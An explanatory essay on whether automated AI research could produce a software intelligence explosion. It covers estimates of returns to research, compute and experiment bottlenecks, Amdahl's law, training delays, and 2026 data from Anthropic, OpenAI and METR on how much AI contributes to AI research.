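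If a is less than 1, the threshold stays the same, but the doubling time changes more slowly. When a is 0.5 and r is 2, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last, instead of 0.71.

The formula is an assumption. Forethought supports it with experience curves, which show that the cost of products such as transistors and solar panels has fallen by a steady percentage with each doubling of total production. But those curves are based on the number of products made rather than the amount of research done, and Forethought thinks the formula is one of the more likely sources of a mistake that would overturn its analysis.

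### How fast algorithms have improved

OpenAI found that the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. Efficiency doubled every four to six months in translation and every 25 days in the video game Dota, but those measurements were rougher and covered shorter periods.

Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training efficiency of language models had doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a gain of 2.8 times a year (95% range 1.8 to 5.3). According to Genewein and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put the gain at about six times a year. The two estimates use different methods and periods, so the higher figure doesn't show that progress has sped up.

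An automated workforce would grow with the efficiency of running models, which can differ from the efficiency of training them. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the efficiency of running models with public weights improves about threefold a year. The price of getting a fixed test score from a commercial model has fallen faster, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year in one estimate and 13 in another, published in 2026. But prices also reflect cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. In 2025 Forethought settled on an estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months, or quadruples each year, for both training and running models.

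These rates are high even for software. In a broader study of algorithms, also cited by Forethought, close to half of the types hardly became more efficient over several decades. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter took less than a year to double. If superintelligence required a very different kind of AI, its algorithms might belong to one of the slower groups.

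### Estimates from under 1 to 4

In an early study, Tamay Besiroglu applied the economists' approach to machine learning and found that research productivity was falling there too. He later worked with Ege Erdil and Anson Ho at Epoch AI to estimate r directly, using the number of researchers in a field as the measure of effort.

Forethought reports their central estimate for image recognition as 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimate for reinforcement learning, measured by how much data a system needs, is 1.6. For three older kinds of software, the estimates are 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan within fixed limits) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

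Epoch's estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and the range for the field closest to modern AI includes 1. A preliminary analysis at Epoch suggested that r was at least as high for language models as for image recognition.

Forethought makes a rougher estimate for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4, which Forethought advises readers to take with "an especially large grain of salt".

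Its best guess for AI software is 1 to 4 while computing power keeps growing, and 0.5 to 2 if computing power stops growing. In the table above, the lower range corresponds to times from 3.3 months to 85 years. In 2022, Davidson's own best guess was 2 for the time when AI can do all AI research. In his 2025 forecast with Houlden, the median was 1.2.

Kokotajlo and Lifland get higher values of r from the guesses behind *AI 2027*. They guess that humans would need five years to get from an AI that matches the median researcher to one that matches the best. That would increase the research stock from 10 years of work to 15, which is 0.58 doublings. They also assume that the AI's work becomes about five times as valuable over this step, which is 2.3 doublings, so r is 2.3 ÷ 0.58, or about 4. If the step takes humans ten years, the stock doubles once and r is 2.3.

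Their later milestones imply that returns fall as AI improves. From the superhuman to the superintelligent researcher, the speed-up factor rises tenfold while the research stock grows 2.25-fold, so r is about 2.8. From there to superintelligence, the factor rises eightfold and the stock nearly fourfold, so r falls to about 1.6. These values come from the forecasters' guesses about people and machines, so they aren't independent evidence that r is above 1.

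### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the spread comes from different ways of counting researchers. If a field has grown steadily for a long time, r is roughly the growth rate of its software divided by the growth rate of its workforce. A threefold gain each year is a continuous growth rate of 110%. Attendance at NeurIPS has grown by 20% a year, which gives an r of 5.5. AI publications have grown by 8% a year, which gives nearly 14, far more than any of these forecasters believes.

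A narrower count, using author lists, would make r 1.2, since those lists grew by about 91% a year between the GPT-3 paper in 2020 and the Gemini 2.5 report in 2025. Author lists are a poor measure too, because the teams drew on ideas from thousands of researchers elsewhere. But the whole range from 1.2 to 5.5 comes from changing the headcount while keeping the same rate of algorithmic progress.

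The estimates also measure different kinds of improvement. Epoch's figure for image recognition covers the computation needed to train a system to a fixed score. It leaves out more efficient ways to run the trained system, better prompts, and software that lets a model use tools. Forethought thinks such gains might raise r by up to a factor of two.

Abilities that no earlier system had are even harder to measure this way, because there is no earlier computation requirement to compare them with. Forethought counts a new ability as a doubling if it raises the output of an AI workforce as much as doubling the workforce would. On that basis, new abilities might double r again. Both adjustments are judgements, and together they could raise an estimate of r from 1.4 to 5.6.

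Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the value of the AI's work from the start, and they say their values of r tend to be higher than Davidson's because they emphasize new abilities. Their 4 and Epoch's 1.4 therefore don't contradict each other. Suppose one very good researcher contributes as much as three ordinary ones. A software improvement that turns ordinary AI researchers into very good ones would then count as about one and a half doublings on their measure, but an efficiency measure could miss it entirely if the number of copies stayed the same.

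Growth in computing power, by contrast, may have led these estimates to credit people with too much of the progress, since researchers had more computation to experiment with every year. Larger computers also kept making new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, and these had easy improvements that nobody had yet found. Forethought cuts its range in half to allow for both effects, but the size of that cut is also a guess.

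An estimate of r from 2012 to 2022 may also be too high for the first AI that can do all AI research, because r must fall to zero as software approaches the physical limit of fixed hardware. Forethought expects that limit to be far above this AI's level, based on the same kind of comparison with human learning that Davidson and Houlden make. If so, r might stay above 1 for a long time, but the comparison gives little evidence of how quickly it would fall.

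Historical data alone seems to favour an r above 1. The main reason to expect a lower value is that computing power grew throughout the period, and nobody has measured well how much to correct for that growth. Any confident estimate of r with fixed hardware therefore relies mostly on judgement about the size of the correction.

### Thorstad's objection and the 18-fold reply

In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than people. One of his main reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. If researchers make the easiest discoveries first, even a constant rate of improvement takes more and more effort, as happened in chip research. Accelerating improvement requires effort to grow faster still, and Thorstad sees no good reason to expect that to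 continue for long.

He is right that advocates of an intelligence explosion can't assume that each improvement will make the next one easier. But diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion, because every value of r in the formula allows for them. His argument succeeds if r is below 1, and the economists' evidence on that is mixed. With a = 1, their result for the US economy implies an r of about 0.4, and their result for chips implies about 5. Davidson's separate hardware estimates are about 7 for computing in general and 5 for graphics chips, though both may be somewhat too high.

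Chip research is therefore a weak example for Thorstad's argument. If better chips had supplied proportionally more chip researchers, progress would have sped up despite the 18-fold rise in difficulty. The economy as a whole is a better example. AI software has improved at a pace more like that of chips, but this is weaker evidence about how it would improve on fixed hardware.

Genewein and colleagues reply more practically that training 18 times as many human researchers takes years, but a company could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new chips. With effective compute growing about tenfold a year, the same budget would pay for 18 times as many after a little over a year. They acknowledge that part of that growth comes from higher spending. Without the extra spending, an 18-fold increase would take nearly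 two years at the growth rates they use, and with better algorithms alone it would take more than two and a half.

How much the extra researchers would achieve depends on r. In chip research, an 18-fold increase in researchers kept progress steady through 21 doublings. The same increase in AI software research would sustain only five doublings if r were 1.2, and only three if it were 0.7. After that, the company would need another 18-fold increase. The reply shows that AI could very quickly offset a fall in research productivity that chip researchers took four decades to offset, but not that it could keep doing so on a fixed stock of chips.

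Genewein and colleagues think harder research may be only a minor obstacle, unless progress stops before AI systems become useful researchers. They find it hard to believe that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would make no real difference. They are probably right, but a large difference is compatible with Thorstad's view, because a company could make several years' worth of progress in one year and then slow down. Genewein and colleagues also call sustained acceleration a strong assumption and note that growth in finite systems usually follows an S-shaped curve and levels off.

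### Data that would narrow the range

The most useful missing number is how much skilled work goes into improving AI software each year. AI companies could supply it from staff records by counting the hours people spend on algorithms and training data separately from the hours they spend on products. They would also need to record how much of the work AI did. Forethought recommends that companies measure their software progress continuously and report it to trusted outsiders, partly because an acceleration might otherwise go unnoticed until it was well under way.

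To separate the effect of researchers from that of growing hardware, experimenters could train models using the best methods from each of the past ten years, with the same small amount of compute for each. This would show how quickly algorithms improved at that scale, but some of the improvement would still come from ideas that researchers found using larger machines. It would be better to give several teams a fixed stock of chips for a few years and track how fast their gains shrank. Testing the largest models this way would mean forgoing the benefits of new hardware during those years.

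Efficiency comparisons also need to include new abilities. Researchers could ask how many copies of last year's model, working for how long, would match the new one on a real research project. If no number of copies could match it, the formula would describe that kind of progress poorly.

Even with good records, researchers would need time to find the answer. If the research stock doubles once, software improves 1.7-fold when r is 0.8 and 2.6-fold when r is 1.4. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty in current measurements of algorithmic progress. After three doublings, the gains would be 5-fold and 18-fold, which are much easier to tell apart. At 20% growth a year, three doublings take about ten years. If AI systems made the research stock double every year, three doublings would take three years, but the takeoff researchers were trying to predict might have begun by then.

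## Whether experiments limit what more researchers can do

AI researchers have plenty of ideas for improving a model, but they can't reliably tell in advance which ones will work. To test an idea, they train a model with the change and check whether it does better than one trained without it. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a commentary on *AI 2027*, notes that practitioners have likened the work to alchemy.

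Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a typical month of testing in stages. Each team debugs its code on tiny training runs, trains one small model a week, and tests the ideas that still look promising at larger sizes, until the best go into the company's next big model. They assume that the big model takes most of the computing power, but an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% went to experiments.

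Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers sharing 100,000 chips, or 100 chips per researcher (the numbers are invented). If a million AI researchers join them and the company buys no more chips, there is about a tenth of a chip per researcher. The new researchers can plan tests more carefully and write better code, but the chips can't do any more computation than before. How much the new researchers add therefore depends on how far thinking can replace experiments.

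### What a thousandfold rise in labour buys

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If the price of one input falls by 1% relative to the other, buyers increase the amount they use of it, relative to the other, by about σ%. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Let L be research labour and K experiment compute, and set both to 1 today. With equal weights, the usual formula is

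pace of research = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

If σ is 2, the pace is the square of the average of √L and √K. A thousandfold rise in labour, with K held at 1, gives ((31.6 + 1) ÷ 2)², so research goes 266 times as fast. If σ is one half, the pace is 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/K). The same rise then gives 2 ÷ 1.001, so research goes just under twice as fast, and another million researchers would add almost nothing.

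| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with 1,000,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | 250,000 | none |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Any elasticity below 1 limits how fast research can go, but the limit may be too high to matter for a long time. If the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1, a thousandfold rise in labour still makes research at least ten times as fast.

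Economists' estimates for other industries are lower. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, cites 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. The wider range he gives implies ceilings between about 2 and 100. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible for AI, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because clever researchers can redesign experiments in ways that workers in a washing-machine factory can't match. He also points out that the ratio of labour to capital usually changes only about twofold in these studies, and that the added labour comes from more workers rather than cleverer ones.

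A commenter on the forum copy of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* pointed out that the formula treats both inputs alike. It would therefore imply that, in a world whose only computer was a man with an abacus, modern chips could make AI progress only about four times as fast. Davidson replied that this argument was compelling against the simple formula. He thought it was weaker if the scarce input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest models.

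### Spending at four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity, σ, from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They compared compute per employee with the price of compute relative to wages. If that relative price halves and σ is 2.58, a company uses six times as much compute per employee and spends three times as much on compute for each dollar of wages. If σ is 0.5, it uses only 41% more compute per employee, and compute's share of spending falls.

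Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between research compute and labour, which makes them strong substitutes. They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute it used to train its models, and got −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding labour without adding experiments achieves nothing.

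The results differ because computation got cheaper while models grew even faster. If the price of computation falls tenfold while the largest model comes to need a thousand times as much, an experiment at 1% of the largest model's size costs a hundred times as much as before. The companies moved their spending from wages towards compute. If the relevant price is that of computation, which fell, this shift is consistent with compute being a substitute for labour. But if it is the price of near-frontier experiments, which rose, the shift suggests that labour couldn't replace them.

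The data don't show which account is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for research compute, from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, which they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts the same series on both sides of their equation, because research compute is training compute divided by three. The 90% estimate for OpenAI implies a ratio of nine to one in the same year. An error of that size wouldn't matter if the ratio had never changed, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

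The finding that compute and labour are substitutes is also less secure than the estimate of 2.58 makes it seem. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers the estimate to 1.49, and calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the results of all their checks qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below the threshold for substitutes. In the formula with equal weights, a value of 0.89 would put the ceiling at more than 300 times today's pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote a year later, calls their findings inconclusive.

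In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) take an elasticity of exactly 1 as a baseline. They guess that compute makes up about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending, and give it that weight in the formula. A thousandfold rise in labour then makes research only ten times as fast, instead of 32. The same weighting divides r, the returns to research, by three. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports the original central estimates of r as 1.2 to 1.9, so the corrected ones are about 0.4 to 0.6.

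With r below 1, progress slows after AI takes over the research, but it might slow gradually. If the first doubling of software took a month and AI researchers didn't duplicate each other's work, each later doubling would take 14% to 41% longer than the last. The first ten doublings would take between 20 months and a little over six years.

Ho and Whitfill would prefer experiments to more statistics on old data. For example, an experiment could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each group discovers. Recent theory doesn't settle the question either. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers and leaves experiment compute to later work.

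### How small a useful experiment can be

The two estimates by Whitfill and Wu would matter less if researchers could learn what they need from small models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in training Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have produced half of them with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with eight H100 chips. Renting all eight costs about $105,000 a year at the price MIT FutureTech uses.

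But Barnett counts every innovation equally. In the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, two changes produced most of the gain in efficiency, and they mattered most at large scale. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, also concludes that the improvements that most help large models take the most compute to find and confirm. The half of the innovations that needed less compute could therefore account for much less than half of the progress. Barnett also found that the requirements of resource-intensive innovations doubled each year.

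Researchers can sometimes use small models to predict how large ones will perform. Forethought points out that OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. But forecasting how one design improves with size is easier than picking the best of several new designs, because a design that performs worse than others at small scale may perform better at large scale.

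Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. When efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many tests of models at a given level of ability. A sceptic would answer that the company's best model improves as well, so the number of tests near the frontier stays the same. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it didn't. This is good evidence that they aren't strictly necessary. But the number of researchers grew quickly over the same years, which may have made up for some of the progress lost by running fewer large tests.

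### What AI researchers expect

A few small surveys have asked researchers about this. In March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined that everyone at their company had 30 AI copies of themselves working 30 times as fast. They estimated that AI progress would be 1.5 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of about 5. When they estimated the separate benefits, such as catching bugs before a run or choosing better priorities, the answers multiplied to a speedup of about 14, so their estimates weren't very consistent.

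The question was about all AI progress, not only software, with computing power still growing at its usual rate. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the 5 to 10 to get a figure for software, because about half of recent progress came from more training compute. A tenfold gain from 900 times the labour fits an elasticity of 0.83 with equal weights, which caps the gain at 32-fold. It fits almost as well with an elasticity of 1 and a weight of one third on labour, which sets no cap. We therefore couldn't determine from even a perfectly accurate answer to this question whether there is a cap.

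Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite two informal polls about changing the amount of compute.

| Respondents | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 185 people on Twitter | Pace with ten times the compute | between 1.2 and 2 times as fast, towards the high end |
| 6 AI safety researchers on Slack | Pace with ten times the compute | 1.18 times as fast |
| The same 6 | Pace with a tenth of the compute | 0.6 times as fast |

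Compute matters much less by these answers than by its share of spending. If compute has a weight of two-thirds and the elasticity is 1, ten times the compute would make research 4.6 times as fast, and a tenth of the compute would slow it to 22% of its present pace. The respondents' own work may need less compute than frontier research, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 0.6 to 0.4 before using it in *AI 2027*.

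In the survey behind the rise from 25 to 250 in *AI 2027*, eight researchers compared a company where everyone was as good as its best employee with one where everyone was as good as its median employee. Their median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast at the first company. A real company already has some excellent people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that raising all its staff to the level of the best would speed up research only 2.5-fold. They expect a smaller gain from an AI workforce made up mostly of copies, which would share the same blind spots. None of the eight had seen a company staffed entirely by people as good as its best. Still, their answers suggest that better researchers get far more out of the same chips, an effect that the formula misses if L is only a headcount.

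### The slowest step and the yield of each test

Amdahl's law makes precise the objection that experiments would keep research from becoming very fast. Suppose that testing an idea takes ten days: four to write the code, one to plan the test and interpret it, and five to run it. If AI writes the code a hundred times as fast, the cycle still takes about six days, so research goes 1.7 times as fast. If all the human work took no time, the cycle would take five days and research would go twice as fast. An elasticity of one half gives the same ceiling, because the two formulas are identical when experiments take up half of the original cycle.

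Faster coding can also help a company make better use of its chips. Companies normally divide their chips among several projects, because a single team would leave them idle while it wrote code. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that giving the best team all the chips instead of a fifth would make it about 1.5 times as fast today, but about five times as fast if coding took almost no time. Combining this with gains from smaller tests, less waste and more informative designs, they calculate an overall speed-up of 5.8 for a superhuman coder, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. They settle on 5 as their estimate.

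Much larger speed-ups require learning far more from each experiment. In the ten-day example, with the running time unchanged, a 25-fold speed-up requires each test to yield 12.5 times as much progress as today, a 250-fold speed-up 125 times as much, and a 2,000-fold speed-up 1,000 times as much. Second Thoughts gives one way to reach the 2,500-fold speed-up in the *AI 2027* scenario, by choosing experiments ten times as well, learning five times as much from each, avoiding bugs that would have ruined half of them, and using one twenty-fifth as much compute per test.

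Each of these gains has a limit. If bugs ruin half of all tests, removing them can at most double the number of useful results. If one idea in twenty works, a researcher who never picked a bad one would make progress twenty times as fast. To go beyond that, the researcher needs better ideas, or tests that settle several questions at once. Tests can shrink only until their results stop predicting what happens in a large model. The AI may also need new experiments to keep its judgement current.

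The reply to Amdahl's law is therefore convincing for speed-ups of perhaps ten or twenty times, which researchers could reach largely by wasting fewer experiments. Speed-ups of hundreds of times require an AI that can predict most results without running the experiment, or that finds ideas much more valuable than those people have tested so far. Either is possible, but surveys comparing today's researchers with each other provide little evidence about whether an AI could do it.

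### Waiting for a model to train

Training time would delay takeoff even if a company had enough chips for all its experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, current large training runs take three months or more. If superintelligence took ten generations of models, each designed by the one before and trained from scratch, training alone would take at least two and a half years at that rate, however many researchers the company had.

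Companies could avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model with further training or better tools. They could also shorten the training runs. If the first took three months and each later run took two-thirds as long as the one before, any number of them would fit into nine months. Forethought notes that companies choose the length of a run by weighing the benefit of finishing earlier against the drawbacks, and that rapid progress would make finishing early much more valuable.

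But on the same chips, a training run two-thirds as long does only two-thirds as much computation. Efficiency would have to rise by half in each generation just to produce an equally good model. Even Forethought, which expects training time to cause only a delay, concedes that steadily shorter runs might be incompatible with r staying above 1. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much such delays would slow progress.

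## What AI systems have so far added to AI research

By 2026 AI systems were doing enough of the work at leading AI companies that some of these forecasts could be checked against real data. Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish figures on how much of their own research AI carries out. Almost all the figures are self-reported, and both companies sell the systems they are measuring. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the existing evidence is insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research and depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

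Most of these figures count work that AI does. Takeoff depends on whether better models arrive sooner, which is much harder to measure.

### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the share at 1% in March, so nearly all of the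 rise came in the five months from March to August.

These percentages, which Anthropic worked out from Slack messages and other internal records, don't translate directly into speed. If they refer to working time, the work Claude leads now takes no time, and everything else takes as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. If Claude also doubled the speed of the 64% on which it collaborates, research would go about 2.4 times as fast.

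The share could also rise without existing work getting faster. If a company did 100 tasks as before and had Claude do 35 more that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude would lead 26% of the total. The benefit would depend on what the extra tasks were worth. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, so the total probably includes a lot of extra work.

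Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* covers how well AI does particular research tasks. On CORE-Bench, a model has to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. On a test of speeding up training code, Claude's speedup rose from 3-fold to 52-fold in under a year, according to the website Gaugr.

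Anthropic also tested judgement by comparing the next steps that models and people chose in research sessions. The news site gentic.news reports that the best model's choice beat the human one 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These results are more directly relevant to takeoff than the coding results, because the fastest forecasts assume AI with far better research taste than any person. But 64% is a modest lead, and choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing which project to pursue.

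The 52-fold improvement also needs careful interpretation, because slow code is easier to speed up than code that experts have already optimised. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tested AI models on the harder task using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports METR's very uncertain estimate that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours and cost roughly $2,500. At that rate, the 33-fold gain would have taken about 5,600 hours, or just under three years of full-time work for one person. METR gave six AI models the optimised code from March 2026 and a budget of up to $10,000, which would have paid for a gain of about 4% from people. AI agents have made only small contributions to the speedrun so far.

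Researchers' own estimates of the help they get are higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, also reported by gentic.news, the median respondent estimated that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model increased their output fourfold. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's survey of how staff used its models provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

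### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

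Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of how much the agent gets done. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

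The results by type of task show more about what the agents can do. Their success rate generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI counted only tasks with a clear outcome, which probably suit agents best.

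OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by stage of research. Every category grew between January and August, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

The most convincing evidence that AI systems help researchers is that researchers now post fewer requests for technical support from other teams. Several teams that held sessions to help people fix their experiments saw attendance fall, and one has ended its sessions to work on other improvements. Researchers might exaggerate how productive an agent makes them, but they are unlikely to stop asking for help they still need.

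### Why much more code can mean little more progress

The average Anthropic engineer merged roughly eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though nobody at the company claims that its models are improving eight times as fast.

One reason is that somebody has to check the code. An engineer who spent four hours a week reviewing colleagues' work would need 32 hours to review eight times as much code with the same care. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic, which calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

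Research also needs computing power. Ho and Whitfill's baseline gives labour a weight of one third and compute two thirds, so eight times as much labour on the same chips would only double the pace of research (8^(1/3) = 2). Even that assumes that researchers produce only code and that every line is as useful as before. The extra lines are probably less useful, because people wrote the most valuable code first when writing it took more effort.

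OpenAI's count of experiments has the same weakness. The number per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so the count can't show how much of the increase came from agents. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main obstacle to faster progress.

### Whether progress has sped up

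Epoch AI believes that the best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 37 benchmarks, began to rise faster in early 2024. AI systems doing research can hardly have caused that change, since Anthropic released Claude Code, its programming agent, a year later. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, from the spring of 2026, Benjamin Todd concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration.

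The strongest evidence for a real effect comes from a newer analysis by METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's progress had sped up in late 2025. Noahpinion's blog post *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's conclusion that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and its guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR is an outside organisation that had already criticised Anthropic's reporting, so its view deserves more weight than the company's own. But the analysis is hard for anyone else to check because it uses unpublished data, including a private version of the capabilities index.

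The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If Anthropic's pace had risen by 50%, AI would account for 40 percentage points of the rise and other causes for 10. The company could also keep progressing at 1.5 times its earlier pace without accelerating further.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, which Noahpinion published in September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. According to Noahpinion's summary, he argues that agents in OpenAI's data automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before, and that AI progress as a whole shows no sign of accelerating. METR's finding weakens the last reason in Anthropic's case, but it concerns one company's private index rather than the whole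 field.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress takes more research spending than before. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even as each improvement takes more work, because more contributors work in parallel and share what they learn. It therefore counts progress as "recursive gain" only if a system helps produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources.

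### How strong the feedback would have to be

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, tries to calculate how far AI is from "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up without more people, chips or other outside inputs. It describes a feedback loop in which more research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add research effort. Each of these three links has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. If the three elasticities multiply to more than 1, each pass through the loop produces a larger percentage gain than the one before.

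The first elasticity is the returns to research, r. Cunningham and his co-authors set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort, which here includes computing power, have both roughly tripled each year. For the second link, they find that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the ECI. To keep the loop going, those 0.065 points must add 1% to research effort, so a full point must add about 15% (1 ÷ 0.065).

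Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers, and one influential study found that it made them less productive. If AI has since raised research effort fourfold, as Anthropic's staff estimated for their own output, the gain is 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). A gain of 15% per point would have raised it more than ninefold. Cunningham and his co-authors conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, and they think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

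The answer is sensitive to the inputs. The table changes one assumption at a time, using other numbers from the paper where available.

| Assumption | Gain in research effort per ECI point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's calculation | 9% | 15% |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, a third of research costs | 3% | 15% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 19% | 15% |
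| Algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold | 9% | 7% |

The second row is probably closest to the truth about costs, and it leaves the feedback about five times too weak, at the lower end of Naam's range. But there is some support for the third row too. Cunningham and his co-authors think the gain per point is rising, since GPT-5 helped researchers far more than GPT-2 did, and an average over 16 points hides any recent rise. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) quotes two of them, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who call the calibration "very loose" and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

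An acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become superb at improving algorithms whose results a program can check, such as the code that runs a model efficiently, without getting much better at the messier work that most of the economy needs. The acceleration could also be brief. If the low-level code on a chip already runs at half the maximum speed, perfect code can only double that speed. AI would then have to improve some other part of training, perhaps one where results are slower to check.

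The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about how far such work could go. Noahpinion quotes his argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem three years later. Both fields have many easy gains that reward persistence. But a proof checker can check a proof immediately, while testing an idea for training a large model may require an expensive run.

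### A warning from inside the companies

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) has more than 20 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The company researchers signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek news report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (InfoCom, 2026).

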